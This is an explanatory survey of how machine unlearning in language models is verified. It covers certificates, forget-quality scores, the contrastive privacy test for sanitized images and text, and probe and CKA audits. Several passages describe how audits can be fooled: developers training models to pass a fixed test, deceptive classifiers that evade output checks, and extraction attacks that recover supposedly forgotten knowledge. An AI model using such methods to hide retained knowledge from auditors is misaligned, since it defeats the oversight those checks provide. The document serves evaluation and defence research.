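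The two studies may be compatible, since they used different models and scored answers differently. A model can also resist every prompt in a test and still contain the knowledge. TAR, which appears in both studies, withstood the prompts in 2025, but 新智元 lists it among the methods that suppressed the answer near the output.

Newer unlearning methods have not yet undergone tests as long as those for filtering. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a method that limits damage by preserving the directions in a model's internal states that it uses to answer closely related harmless questions. One version lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score of IBM's Granite-4.2-3B from 38.4% to 31.5%, removing about half of its margin over guessing. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, the score fell only from 41.1% to 39.1%. Accuracy on the matching harmless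 questions stayed at 99.6% or higher.

Ronchetti reports that the method resisted retraining for all 100 steps of the test, while a model unlearned in the standard way regained half of its lost ability within 30 steps. The test in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps, so Ronchetti's test was too short to show whether the method would last as long as filtering.

### One matched statistic

Researchers often support a claim of unlearning by showing that the unlearned model matches a retrained one on some score. If the two models are indistinguishable, they match on every score, because computing a score is post-processing. Models that match on one score can still differ in almost any other way.

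Suppose a retrained model picks answers at random on a four-option multiple-choice test and scores 25%. A second model can write out every correct answer but always picks A on the test. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it also scores 25%. The test can't detect the difference between the models, though asking both to write out their answers would reveal it. A certificate would rule out this difference.

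Even an accurate score may be too coarse to check a certificate. Anthropic's filtered model scored 30.8% on hazardous questions. If that was its average over many training runs, a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 would require the unlearned model's average to lie between 27.9% and 34.0%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, so even if a developer left that model unchanged, this score could not rule out that it met this very strict certificate.

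Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, measured how much knowledge a model can retain despite a good unlearning score. Microsoft Research presented the results in a November 2026 blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on TOFU's questions about invented authors. They then used four methods that change the model's weights to remove two of these invented authors, who accounted for 40 questions.

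Several of the methods reached a forget quality above 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. For each question, it uses the ratio of the probabilities a model gives to false answers and to a correct one. The score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the two models' ratios follow the same distribution.

A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, which is easy to achieve with only 40 questions. The share of questions below a given ratio can differ by almost 30 percentage points between the two models without being significant at the usual 5% level. The test also doesn't pair the ratios by question. Because it uses fixed questions and answers, it doesn't measure what a determined questioner could obtain.

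Gupta and colleagues used another language model to generate questions for the unlearned models and adapt the ones that failed. They then used a judge model to score how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the replies leaked information, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leakage of just 2.95%, so a test that varied only the language would have missed most of the leakage.

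The exact leak rates are uncertain. Any reply the judge scored above 0.2 counted as a leak, including partial answers, and human reviewers agreed with the judge on seven of the ten replies they checked. But the judge's scores correlated closely with a simple measure of word overlap with the correct answers, so the high rates are unlikely to be an artifact of the judge.

Gupta and colleagues compare the leakage with that of the original model, but testing a certificate would require comparing it with the leakage of a model trained without the two authors. That model's leakage rate would probably be above zero, because some questions were multiple-choice and a model can guess. The table shows the smallest ε that a certificate could have for different assumed values of this rate, if δ is zero and the measured rates are typical of many runs.

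| Assumed leakage of the retrained model | Lowest rate after unlearning (72.8%) | Highest rate after unlearning (84.3%) | No unlearning (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If the retrained model leaked 10% of the time, even the best of the four methods could not be certified with ε below 2. On the same evidence, the original model, with no unlearning, would have a minimum ε of 2.2. Both values are only lower limits. The two models would rank far apart on forget quality.

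A model with good forget quality can also fail in the opposite way, by producing nonsense. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) compared several methods on TOFU, using the training epoch with the highest forget quality for each. When the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data, most of the older methods gave mostly nonsense answers, which had far less in common with the correct ones than the retrained model's answers did. A model retrained without any data on an author still writes a fluent, plausible but wrong biography, so an observer could tell it from these unlearned models by reading a single reply.

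## How the contrastive embedding test works

A contrastive embedding test checks for traces of a concept without needing a retrained model for comparison. Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) developed one in *Contrastive Privacy* for sanitized images and texts, such as photographs with blacked-out faces. Their test does not examine a model's weights, and applying it to a trained model requires further assumptions.

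Police departments, courts and hospitals sanitize material before publishing it, but the remaining context can still identify people. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, gave AI agents interview transcripts written from public information about 822 real people. They then masked named entities, such as people and organizations, in a sample of identifiable transcripts. At least one agent with web search still identified the person in 85.3% of that sample. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, warn that evaluations often measure only leakage of explicit identifiers and ignore subtler clues.

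When an auditor asks an AI model whether a sanitized picture still reveals someone, the answer depends on the wording of the question. Bissias and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a sanitized photograph of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and the politician John Kerry. When they asked whether anything in it could identify DiCaprio, the model answered that the man on the right was identifiable as him. When they asked whether anyone could identify him conclusively, it answered no and discussed several of the same details, including a red bracelet. When they asked it to name the two men, it answered Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson.

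### The target and the removed concept

The auditor starts with a target, whatever an outsider should not be able to learn from the published material. In the main example, the target is anything that reveals DiCaprio's identity. Bissias and colleagues call such a target abstract because no program can efficiently list everything in it. It includes his face, and it might also include a film poster, a companion or the backdrop of a conference he attended.

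A sanitizer, the program that edits the material, can remove only what it can recognize. The auditor therefore also specifies the removed concept, a list of recognizable things such as faces, hair and logos. The test is meant to show whether removing everything on the list also hides the target.

The audited set contains the items whose sanitized versions the auditor wants to release. The reference set contains items that show part of the target that is also on the removal list, such as photographs with DiCaprio's face. The auditor keeps the original and sanitized versions of each reference item and publishes neither. Ideally, the reference set would include every possible such item. In practice, the auditor uses a proxy set, a sample meant to represent them all. In all their experiments, Bissias and colleagues used the same collection for both the audited set and the proxy set.

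The last component is a distance mechanism, a program that takes two items and returns a number for how much their meanings differ. This number must be zero or more, the same in either order, and zero when an item is compared with itself. Two different items may also have distance zero, since an embedding model can give both the same vector.

### The inequality

Let x be an audited item and y a reference item, and let x′ and y′ be their sanitized versions. For every such pair, the test requires that

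dist(x′, y) + r > dist(x′, y′).

If the sanitizer works properly, y and y′ differ only in the removed concept. A sanitized item that is closer to y than to y′ therefore still contains something that the distance mechanism associates with that concept. The number r is a tolerance, and r = 0 gives the strictest test. (The paper writes δ for r.)

The violation for a pair is the amount by which dist(x′, y′) exceeds dist(x′, y), or zero if it does not. The resolution of the test is the largest violation among all pairs, so 0 is the best result. The auditor can look at the pair with the largest violation, which Bissias and colleagues call a decisive witness, to see what the sanitizer may have failed to remove.

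With embeddings, the usual distance is one minus the cosine similarity. If E(x) is the embedding of x, scaled to length 1, the test becomes

E(x′) · (E(y) − E(y′)) < r.

The difference in the brackets points roughly towards the removed concept, and the dot product measures how far the sanitized item still points that way.

In an example with two-coordinate embeddings, sanitizing moves a reference item from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.98), so the difference vector is (0.6, −0.38). A sanitized item at (0.1, 0.995) scores 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.995 × 0.38, or about −0.32, and passes. An item at (0.7, 0.714) scores about 0.15 and fails at r = 0. This item's distance is 0.01 to the original reference and 0.16 to the sanitized one. If these were the only pairs, the resolution would be 0.15.

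The paper's largest collection, with 1,841 emails, has about 3.4 million pairs. The algorithm stores all the difference vectors in a database built for fast searches. For each sanitized item, it then needs to find only the difference vector with the largest dot product, because no other can give a larger violation. Approximate searches are faster but may miss a small violation.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

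Theorem 1 gives conditions under which passing the test means that the target is hidden. It depends on a definition of when two concepts are semantically connected. They are connected if, for every item that shows the first concept and every item that shows the second, removing either concept from its item increases the distance between the two items by more than r.

Bissias and colleagues illustrate this with images of an orange and an apple that are 0.33 apart. Removing the orange increased the distance to 0.41, and removing the apple increased it to 0.42, so this pair satisfies the condition for any r below 0.08. An orange and an iPhone were 0.42 apart. Removing the iPhone reduced the distance to 0.37, which is enough to show that the two concepts are not connected.

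The semantic closure of the removed concept is the set of all properties connected to it. The theorem assumes that this closure contains the whole target. If the target is DiCaprio's identity and the sanitizer removes faces, everything that could identify him must be connected to faces. The theorem also assumes diverse representation, which rules out the case where every reference item looks the same after sanitizing. Under these assumptions, if the test passes on the full reference set, no sanitized item in the audited set shows any property of the target.

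The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the test passes, but a sanitized item x′ still shows some property q of the target, such as a film poster. Semantic closure implies that q is connected to the removed concept. Diverse representation ensures that there is a reference item y whose sanitized version y′ differs from x′, which the definition of a connection requires. Since y shows the removed concept and x′ shows q, removing the concept from y must move it away from x′ by more than r:

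dist(x′, y) + r < dist(x′, y′).

But the test passed, so the opposite inequality holds for the same pair. Both can't be true, so x′ does not show q.

Without diverse representation, a sanitizer could replace every photograph with the same picture of a sign that reads "Leonardo DiCaprio". All the sanitized items would be at distance zero from each other, so the test would pass even though every item names the actor.

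The proof also relies on a faithful sanitizer, meaning one that removes the concept from the reference items. If the sanitizer leaves DiCaprio's face in y, then y and y′ are nearly the same, and sanitizing y can't move it away from x′ as the proof requires. A sanitizer that changes nothing has a resolution of 0, because every difference vector is zero. It fails the strict inequality at r = 0 but passes for any tolerance above zero. The test is therefore better at catching a sanitizer that fails on only some items than one that fails on all of them.

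Semantic closure is the hardest condition to check, because the auditor can't list the target's properties. Bissias and colleagues assume it in each experiment because the sanitizer removes a direct cue, such as a face, a logo or a name. They also explain how this assumption could fail. The condition is strict because it has to hold for every pair of items. When the researchers compared one-sentence descriptions of dogs and cats, at least 90% of the pairs did not meet it, even at r = 0.

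A larger tolerance makes the test easier to pass, but it does not solve this problem because it also requires stronger connections. The semantic closure therefore shrinks, and the theorem covers fewer targets.

### Photographs of an actor and a restaurant

Bissias and colleagues used seven image-editing models to test 34 ways of sanitizing 30 photographs of DiCaprio. Some models received a list of things to black out, which came from one of three AI models or from one of the researchers. Others received only the instruction to hide the identity of the celebrities. The distance mechanism was EVA, a version of the CLIP model, which embeds images and text in the same space. The main results give the lowest resolution from three runs of each configuration, except for one editing model that always produces the same output.

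Only three configurations reached a resolution of 0, and the rest ranged from 0.02 to 0.45. The results also varied a lot between runs. Without a list, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 0.53, 0.23 and 0.18, and the main results include only the 0.18.

All three configurations with a resolution of 0 used the researcher's own list, which included faces, necks, flags, logos and maps. The researcher had refined this list by repeatedly running the test on the same photographs, so it may be tailored to what EVA detects. In one of the collections that passed, a sign behind the blacked-out faces clearly spells "Leonardo DiCaprio". Bissias and colleagues call this a false pass and suggest adding text to the list or running a separate check for text in the images.

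The test also raises false alarms. When told to hide all celebrities, one editing model blacked out a woman's face in one photograph but not in another. She was probably an aide to the president of Mexico and had nothing to do with DiCaprio, but the difference between the two edits still produced a violation. Bissias and colleagues call this the concept ambiguity penalty, and it explains most of the largest violations in this experiment. A photograph that a sanitizer has blacked out almost completely causes the same problem, because its difference vector represents everything in the picture.

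An auditor can withhold the items that fail, remove more from them, or narrow the removal list to exclude unrelated people. Some violations seemed to come from real clues. For example, one editing model left in the actress Margot Robbie and a poster for *Once Upon a Time... in Hollywood*, in which DiCaprio starred.

McDonald's was harder to hide because many things are associated with the brand. On 49 photographs that all showed its logo, no configuration scored below 0.16, and the worst scored 0.54. The segmentation model SAM3 combined with the researcher's list scored 0 on nine of these photographs but 0.31 on all 49.

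The resolution is a maximum over all pairs, so for a fixed set of edits, adding items to the proxy set can never lower it. A larger proxy set covers more of the target but also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Bissias and colleagues recommend a set just large enough to represent the target, but the auditor still has to choose that set, and the choice affects the score.

Blacking out the whole image would also remove the clues, so the evaluation measures how much of each image's meaning remains, using the cosine similarity between its embeddings before and after editing. The best passing configuration for DiCaprio had a similarity of 0.61 out of 1. Larger and newer editing models had no clear advantage.

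### Film comments and Enron emails

For text, Bissias and colleagues used 49 Reddit comments that mentioned the *Avengers* films. They asked 15 language models to remove anything that could identify the film, and measured distances with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text embedding model. The resolutions ranged from 0.17 to 0.34.

The models often made the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 removed "Iron Man" and "Avengers" from one comment but left "superhero movie", which linked it to a comment listing several superhero films. The same pair of comments produced the largest violation for three other models.

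GLiNER2, an entity recognizer that finds words in user-supplied categories, scored 0.18 on the same comments. On a subset of nine, it scored 0 and the best language model scored 0.04. But its removal list was handmade and included ordinary words such as "battle", "first" and "die", so this result may depend on the particular comments.

The largest experiment used 1,841 emails from the energy company Enron that mentioned its chairman, Ken Lay. Bissias and colleagues tried to hide his identity with four standard tools for removing personal information, including Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2026 for anyone to download. They set every tool to remove as much as its standard options allowed.

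| Tool | Resolution | Emails that still contained "Ken Lay" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.305 | 225 (12.2%) |
| AWS Comprehend | 0.195 | 9 (0.5%) |
| Microsoft Presidio | 0.191 | 17 (0.9%) |
| Google Cloud DLP | 0.143 | 0 |

For the first three tools, the largest violation involved an email that still contained the full name. A simple text search would have found every such email. The test was more useful for Cloud DLP, which had removed the name everywhere. Its largest violation involved an email to someone who, according to the text, had sold $101 million of Enron shares while encouraging the staff to buy them. A reader who knows the company's history could probably work out who that was.

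The resolution depends only on the worst pair, so it does not measure how often a tool fails. Comprehend left the name in fewer emails than Presidio but had a slightly higher resolution. An auditor who wants to know how many items need more work has to look at all the violations.

### How large a violation matters

A resolution of 0.2 has no obvious meaning, so Bissias and colleagues compared familiar concepts. For each pair of items, they calculated the value of r below which the pair still satisfies the condition for a semantic connection. The table gives the 95th percentile of these values.

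| Concepts | Images (EVA) | Text (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|
| Desk and paperclip | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| Car and boat | 0.101 | 0 |
| Dog and cat | 0.246 | 0.007 |
| Orange and lemon | 0.341 | 0.063 |

An auditor who accepts a resolution just above 0.246 for images assumes that an attacker would miss about 95% of the dog–cat associations that EVA can measure. Most of the McDonald's configurations exceeded that level.

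Text scores fall in a much lower range than image scores. Even for oranges and lemons, 99% of the text pairs scored 0.085 or less, half the best language model's score of 0.17 on the *Avengers* comments. That score is therefore high for text, though it may look moderate next to the image results. The Enron scores come from a smaller version of the embedding model, so the table is only a rough guide to them.

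### Dependence on the embedding model

The test can find only associations that the embedding model has learned. A model trained on public images will recognize a famous actor, but its training data probably doesn't include a given private individual. Bissias and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 100 generated images of an invented child, who appeared in ten scenarios with some recurring objects. After they blacked out the child's head and skin, the test gave a resolution of 0 with the embedding model SigLIP 2.

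They then fine-tuned SigLIP 2 on these images and on 100 images of a second invented child, labeling each image only with which child it showed. On the same sanitized images, the fine-tuned model gave a resolution of 0.148. When they also blacked out the clothing, the resolution returned to 0.

The auditor did not have to specify clothing as a clue. However, fine-tuning on only two children rewards the model for learning any difference between them, including accidental ones, so some of what it learns may not help an attacker pick the child out from thousands of others. The auditor also needs enough labeled examples of the target, which may be hard to collect for a private person.

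Embedding models can give different results even for a well-known target. Bissias and colleagues repeated the DiCaprio test on all 94 sanitized collections from the individual runs, using EVA, SigLIP 2 and a third model, MetaCLIP 2. They then compared how the models ranked the collections, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.72 between EVA and SigLIP 2, 0.57 between SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, and 0.35 between EVA and MetaCLIP 2.

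The models' results agreed less about which collections were clean. Four collections had a resolution of 0 with EVA, eleven with SigLIP 2 and two with MetaCLIP 2, but none had a 0 with all three. Some differences were small. The four collections with a 0 from EVA had values between 0.01 and 0.05 with MetaCLIP 2. Others were large. One collection scored 0.38 with EVA and 0.27 with MetaCLIP 2 but 0 with SigLIP 2, so an auditor who had used only SigLIP 2 would have considered it clean.

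Bissias and colleagues recommend using several different models for sensitive releases. This reduces the risk of missing a leak that one model fails to detect, but the models may share the same weaknesses. For example, cosine similarity often misses small changes that reverse the meaning of a long sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 after one of them was negated. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that text embedding models can fail to recognize people, things or events even in simple cases. A single revealing detail in a long document could therefore have little effect on its embedding.

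Other tests of sanitized text also depend on how the auditor scores the results. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) rescored the same medical, legal and social media texts in different ways. In many tests, a language model guesses a hidden attribute, such as a patient's sex, and wrong guesses count as a sign of privacy. A misleading edit can cause wrong guesses without removing the real information, so this scoring can favor the worse edit.

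### Conditions on the auditor and the sanitizer

Bissias and colleagues describe the practical test as a diagnostic whose result depends on the chosen models and data. The theorem needs the full reference set, but an auditor has only a proxy set and can't test for associations missing from it. The programs that measure distances and sanitize the items also make errors at rates that are hard to measure. For these reasons, Bissias and colleagues do not claim an unconditional guarantee and contrast their test with the formal guarantees of differential privacy.

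The attacker in the formal model sees only the sanitized items, but may know a lot about the world. The test represents this knowledge with the embedding model, so it can underestimate an attacker who knows more. Wen and Li's agents, for instance, could search the web for facts that an embedding model may never have learned.

Bissias and colleagues also assume that the auditor is honest and that nobody designed the sanitizer to pass the test while keeping the target recognizable. A dishonest developer could train a sanitizer against the auditor's embedding model to leave in information that the model does not detect, just as EVA did not detect DiCaprio's name on the sign. Bissias and colleagues leave such sanitizers to future work.

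## Applying the contrastive test to model weights

Nobody appears to have published a contrastive privacy test of an unlearned model. Bissias and colleagues designed the test for edited files, and model weights contain no face or name to black out. An auditor could still apply it to three things that have embeddings: the filtered training corpus, the text that an unlearned model writes, and the model's internal states. The table shows how the parts of the test could be adapted. These adaptations are proposals that have not yet been tested in experiments.

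| What the auditor tests | Sanitized item (x′) | Reference pair (y and y′) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered corpus | A document that the filter kept | A hazardous document, and a copy without the hazardous passages | From a text embedding model |
| Model's writing | An answer from the unlearned model | A text that explains the concept, and an edited copy that does not | From a text embedding model |
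| Internal states | The unlearned model's state for a prompt | The original model's states for a text with the concept and for an edited copy | Cosine distance between states |

In the original test, a single sanitizer edits both the audited items and the references, but the theorem's proof only requires it to edit the references. The audited item x′ can come from anywhere, so an auditor can edit the references with one program and test documents or answers from another source.

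The other conditions still apply. The editing program must be deterministic and must remove the concept, the references must be complete, and at least two of them must differ after editing. The distance must also connect everything in the target to the removed concept, a condition called semantic closure.

### Testing a filtered corpus

Data filters usually delete whole documents. If the auditor treats deletion as the sanitizer, every hazardous reference becomes the same empty text, which violates the condition that some references differ after editing. The proof would still work for any kept document that is not empty, but the comparison would be useless, because even a harmless document such as a cake recipe might be closer to a hazardous paper than to empty text. The auditor should instead cut only the hazardous passages from each reference.

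Semantic closure is harder to satisfy. It requires every document that reveals part of the technique to be closer to each hazardous reference than to the edited copy. A paper on enhancing one virus may meet this condition for references about a related virus, but a supplier's catalog that happens to list a key material probably would not.

Even without the theorem, the test could help find documents that a filter missed, which are the weakest point of certificates. According to Bissias and colleagues, the computation in the exact test grows with the number of audited items, the number of references and the length of the embeddings. For 100 million documents, 1,000 references and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, that is about 100 trillion multiplications, which one AI processor can do in minutes. Computing the embeddings would take much longer.

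The largest violation among 100 billion pairs would almost certainly be a false alarm, so the auditor would learn little from the resolution. Ranking the documents by their violations and reading those at the top would be more useful. The developer could then delete the hazardous ones before training, or add them to the forget set if a model has already trained on them.

The theorem covers one document at a time, so a corpus could pass even if two of its papers together reveal the dangerous step. The test evaluates only the data, so a pass applies to a model's weights only if the developer trains the model from scratch on that corpus.

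### Testing what the model writes

For the model's writing, a separate editing program can make the reference pairs of y and y′. Only the editing has to be deterministic, so the model's answers can vary from run to run. If y and y′ were instead the original and unlearned models' answers to the same question, the resolution could be a perfect 0 even if the unlearning did nothing. This would happen if the model always picks its most likely words, because the two answers would then be identical.

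The theorem applies best to this version of the test. If the theorem's conditions hold, a pass means that none of the collected answers reveals the target, but it guarantees nothing about answers to other prompts. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the same objection to any test with a fixed set of prompts, because a model can seem to forget something in one language and still reveal it in another. A model that refuses every question would also pass, even if it kept all its knowledge.

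Conversely, a model without dangerous knowledge could fail the test. A filtered model might answer a question about pathogen enhancement with confident nonsense about viruses, whose embedding is probably close to that of a correct answer. Even a refusal can fail if it repeats the topic of the question. A violation therefore shows that an answer is about the concept, but not that it is correct. To interpret the result, the auditor would need answers from a filtered model, which is the kind of reference the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

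The auditor can at least check whether an embedding model distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to measure how much the embedding shifts caused by changing a sentence's meaning overlap with those caused by changing only its wording. An auditor could apply this to laboratory instructions, comparing edits that make a correct instruction subtly wrong with edits that only reword it. If the shifts overlap heavily, that embedding model can't distinguish a working protocol from a useless one.

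For images, *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses a test similar to the output test. It compares pictures from a model whose target concept has been erased with positive and negative anchors for that concept in CLIP's embedding space. The anchors are fixed, so the score doesn't use the difference between an item and its edited copy.

### Testing internal states

A model's internal states could reveal knowledge that does not appear in its answers, but the theorem does not apply to them. The original test measures distances with an independent embedding model, which represents what an attacker knows. If the distances come from the audited model's own states, unlearning also changes how distance is measured. A model that has lost a concept no longer places related clues near it, so successful unlearning makes semantic closure fail.

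The two models also have to use the same coordinates. This is roughly true if one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, but two models trained from different seeds can store the same information along different directions.

The test's results depend on its embedding model, so an auditor could use it to compare a model before and after unlearning. When Bissias and colleagues fine-tuned their embedding model on pictures of an invented child, it detected clues it had missed before. Successful unlearning should have the opposite effect. The auditor could remove the concept's name and direct descriptions from a set of texts, then run the test on them twice, using the original model's internal states as embeddings and then the unlearned model's. If the violations fell to the level of a filtered model, the unlearned model would seem to no longer connect the remaining clues with the concept. But scrambling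 the internal states could cause the same fall, so this would not prove that the knowledge is gone.

The closest published work is *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026). For each question about a concept, it subtracts the model's internal state for an anonymized paraphrase from the state for the original question. To measure how well these differences agree across many questions, it divides the questions into ten batches, averages the differences in each batch, and compares the directions of the averages. The score is 0 if all the directions lie along one line and 1 if they are all at right angles to one another.

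In ten language models, questions about Harry Potter scored on average 0.69 lower than questions about TOFU's invented authors, who were not in the models' training data. Some of this gap may be unrelated to knowledge. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so the 100 questions in the test covered at least five people. The 96 Harry Potter questions were all about one fictional world and probably repeated many of the same names, which would make the differences more alike even in a model that had never been trained on the books.

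Peleg and colleagues also tested five unlearning methods and found that models with more scattered differences were harder to restore by putting examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). The relationship changed direction with the type of attack, so an auditor can't treat more scatter as safer in general. Peleg and colleagues argue that there is no true standard for a model's knowledge, because training a model without the concept is too expensive. For hazardous biology, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained in 2025 could now provide such a standard.

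### Probes and shared information

Researchers more often look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. A successful probe does not prove that the model's weights store knowledge of the concept, because the probe may only be detecting words in the prompt. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found that probes identified concepts with 87% accuracy from the average of Llama-3-8B's input vectors, before the model had processed the text. A probe that detects virology would probably work on a filtered model too.

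Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the probes of two models. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, B be the original model's internal state for the text and U the unlearned model's state. The information that each state carries about Y splits into a part that only this model has and a part that both share:

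I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

The part unique to B counts as unlearned knowledge and the shared part as residual knowledge. The shared part is estimated by training one probe on each model's states and requiring the two probes to give the same predictions. Since Y is a yes-or-no label, it carries at most 1 bit of information.

On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 after retraining. RMU pushes the model's internal states for hazardous text in a random direction, so it changes the same states that this audit measures. The score still has some practical value, because its correlation with the success of two attacks was between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a membership inference attack.

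The figures are rough. The unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because the original model is the same. For Llama, the total is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent but 0.89 bits with RMU. Goel and colleagues offer no certified guarantee and describe their estimate as a lower bound on the shared information. A high value is therefore evidence that some knowledge remains, but a low value may mean that the probes missed it.

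### Similarity to retrained models

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare models whose states use different coordinates. It compares which items have similar states in each model, so rotating all of one model's states doesn't change the score. A score of 1 means that the patterns of similarity are the same.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used CKA to compare image classifiers with ten models retrained without one class of CIFAR-10. On images of the deleted class, another retrained model scored 0.80 and the original model scored 0.58. The unlearning methods SCRUB and Amnesiac both reduced accuracy on the class to zero, but the resulting models scored 0.52 and 0.09 respectively. By this measure, SCRUB left the model slightly less similar to the retrained models than it was before unlearning.

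*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found something similar but drew the opposite conclusion, that successful unlearning need not reproduce a retrained model's internal states. That conclusion holds if a developer only wants different behavior, but not if the developer claims a certificate against plain retraining with a small ε. Calculating CKA from the weights is post-processing, so such a certificate would require the CKA scores to be similar too. But even if CKA perfectly separated ten unlearned models from ten retrained ones, the lower bound on ε would be only about 1.1.

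*POUR* (2025) uses the original model for comparison when retraining would take too much compute. This shows how much unlearning changed the model, but not whether it removed the concept. A model's behavior can also change a lot while its internal states hardly change. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) applied unlearning only to text in the image-and-text model LLaVA. The success rate of harmful image prompts fell from 86% to 1%, but the CKA between the old and new states for such images was still 0.95. The model may have kept the knowledge and changed only slightly near the output, or CKA may have been too coarse to detect the removal.

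A cheating developer could fool tests of a model's outputs without changing its internal states. Zhou, Zhu and Liu built two such deceptions for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026). One retrains only the final layer, and the other recognizes the deleted images and returns the kind of answer the model gives for images it wasn't trained on. Both fooled the output tests about 97% of the time. Zhou and colleagues propose checking whether the internal states for the deleted images changed more than those for similar retained images. Their check rejected over 99% of the deceptions, but it counts change as evidence of unlearning, so a method that only scrambles the states for the deleted images could pass.

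### Models trained to pass

Some unlearning methods use embedding distance as their training goal. Spohn, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *Align-then-Unlearn*, attach a small predictor to a language model. From the model's internal states, it learns to predict the embedding that a separate text encoder would give to the next few words. The developer then describes the concept, for example as "Stephen King", and calculates its embedding e. For a predicted embedding ê, the training loss is

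max(0, cos(ê, e) − τ),

where τ is a chosen threshold. The predictor stays fixed while training changes the language model until its predicted embeddings are no longer too similar to e.

The loss often reaches zero before the concept has been removed. Spohn and colleagues therefore retrain the predictor on the model's new internal states and continue unlearning, alternating between the two steps. The retrained predictor still detects the concept after the first round because the model had learned to produce states in which the original predictor could not detect it. An auditor who relied on the original predictor would have passed the model after that round.

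The experiments used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 15 targets. With the strongest setting, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about the targets fell from 47.1% to 13.5%. Accuracy on such questions about related subjects also fell, from 56.2% to 41.5%. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning still succeeded 25.9% of the time, down from 55.8%. The method removed access to much of the knowledge, but a low similarity score would not have shown how much was left.

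Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a different term to existing methods. It pulls the embedding of each forget-set text towards that of a paraphrase and pushes it away from the embeddings of retained texts. They measure entanglement as the spread within the two groups divided by the distance between them. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the term to the SimNPO method reduced entanglement from 20.2 to 5.9.

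This is almost the reverse of linear concept erasure, which makes the averages of the two groups equal. Pushing the groups apart should make them easier for a probe to separate. But the states may still pass a contrastive test that uses the original model's difference vectors, because they have moved away from their positions in the original model. The two tests on embeddings could then give opposite results for the same model.

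Tang and Khanna also checked whether the knowledge was harder to recover. They fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 40 examples from the forget set. Within 32 steps, the model unlearned with plain SimNPO had regained over half of what it had lost. Adding the new term slowed recovery for two of the three methods but did not prevent it. The embeddings had changed much more than the model's resistance to relearning.

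Other methods also work on internal states. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive training to find the features that belong to each concept, but its results do not guarantee complete forgetting. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the states to restrict the update to directions that harmless text hardly uses. A contrastive test of internal states would be less circular for this second method, because its training does not aim at a distance from the concept.

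Developers can train a model to pass any published test. Bissias and colleagues exclude sanitizers designed to pass their test, but an unlearning method that minimizes similarity to a concept is such a sanitizer, even if the developer is honest. The auditor can keep the embedding model secret or train a new probe after the unlearning, as Spohn and colleagues do with their predictor. Either step makes the test harder to pass by accident. A certificate avoids this problem because its inequalities hold for every possible test.

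### The test and the certificate compared

| | Certificate with small ε and δ | Contrastive test |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Distributions of unlearned and reference models | Documents, answers or internal states with reference pairs |
| Worst case or sample | Every possible outcome | The worst pair in a sample |
| Survival under fine-tuning | Yes, relative to the reference model | No, the auditor has to repeat it |
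| Need for retrained models | Usually not for the proof, but many for an audit | Not to run it, but at least one to interpret the score for a model |
| Need to list the concept's documents | Yes, all of them for concept removal | No, but the references have to represent the concept |
| What a pass shows | No attack works much better than on the reference model | The embedding model detected no trace in the sample |
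| What a failure shows | An audit that exceeds ε disproves the claim | A particular pair may contain a trace, or be a false alarm |

The strongest argument for the contrastive test is that certified unlearning needs a list of the documents to forget. Developers can't list every document that teaches virology, but they can collect a few hundred good examples and look for others that resemble them. They could also use the test to find missing documents, add them to the forget set and then run a certified algorithm. The certificate would cover more of the full concept set, though neither step would show that the forget set was complete.

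*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) criticizes the retrained reference model as hard to verify in practice and proposes limiting a measurable quantity of information instead. The contrastive test also avoids this difficulty because its result is measurable, and another auditor with the same texts and embedding model can repeat the calculation.

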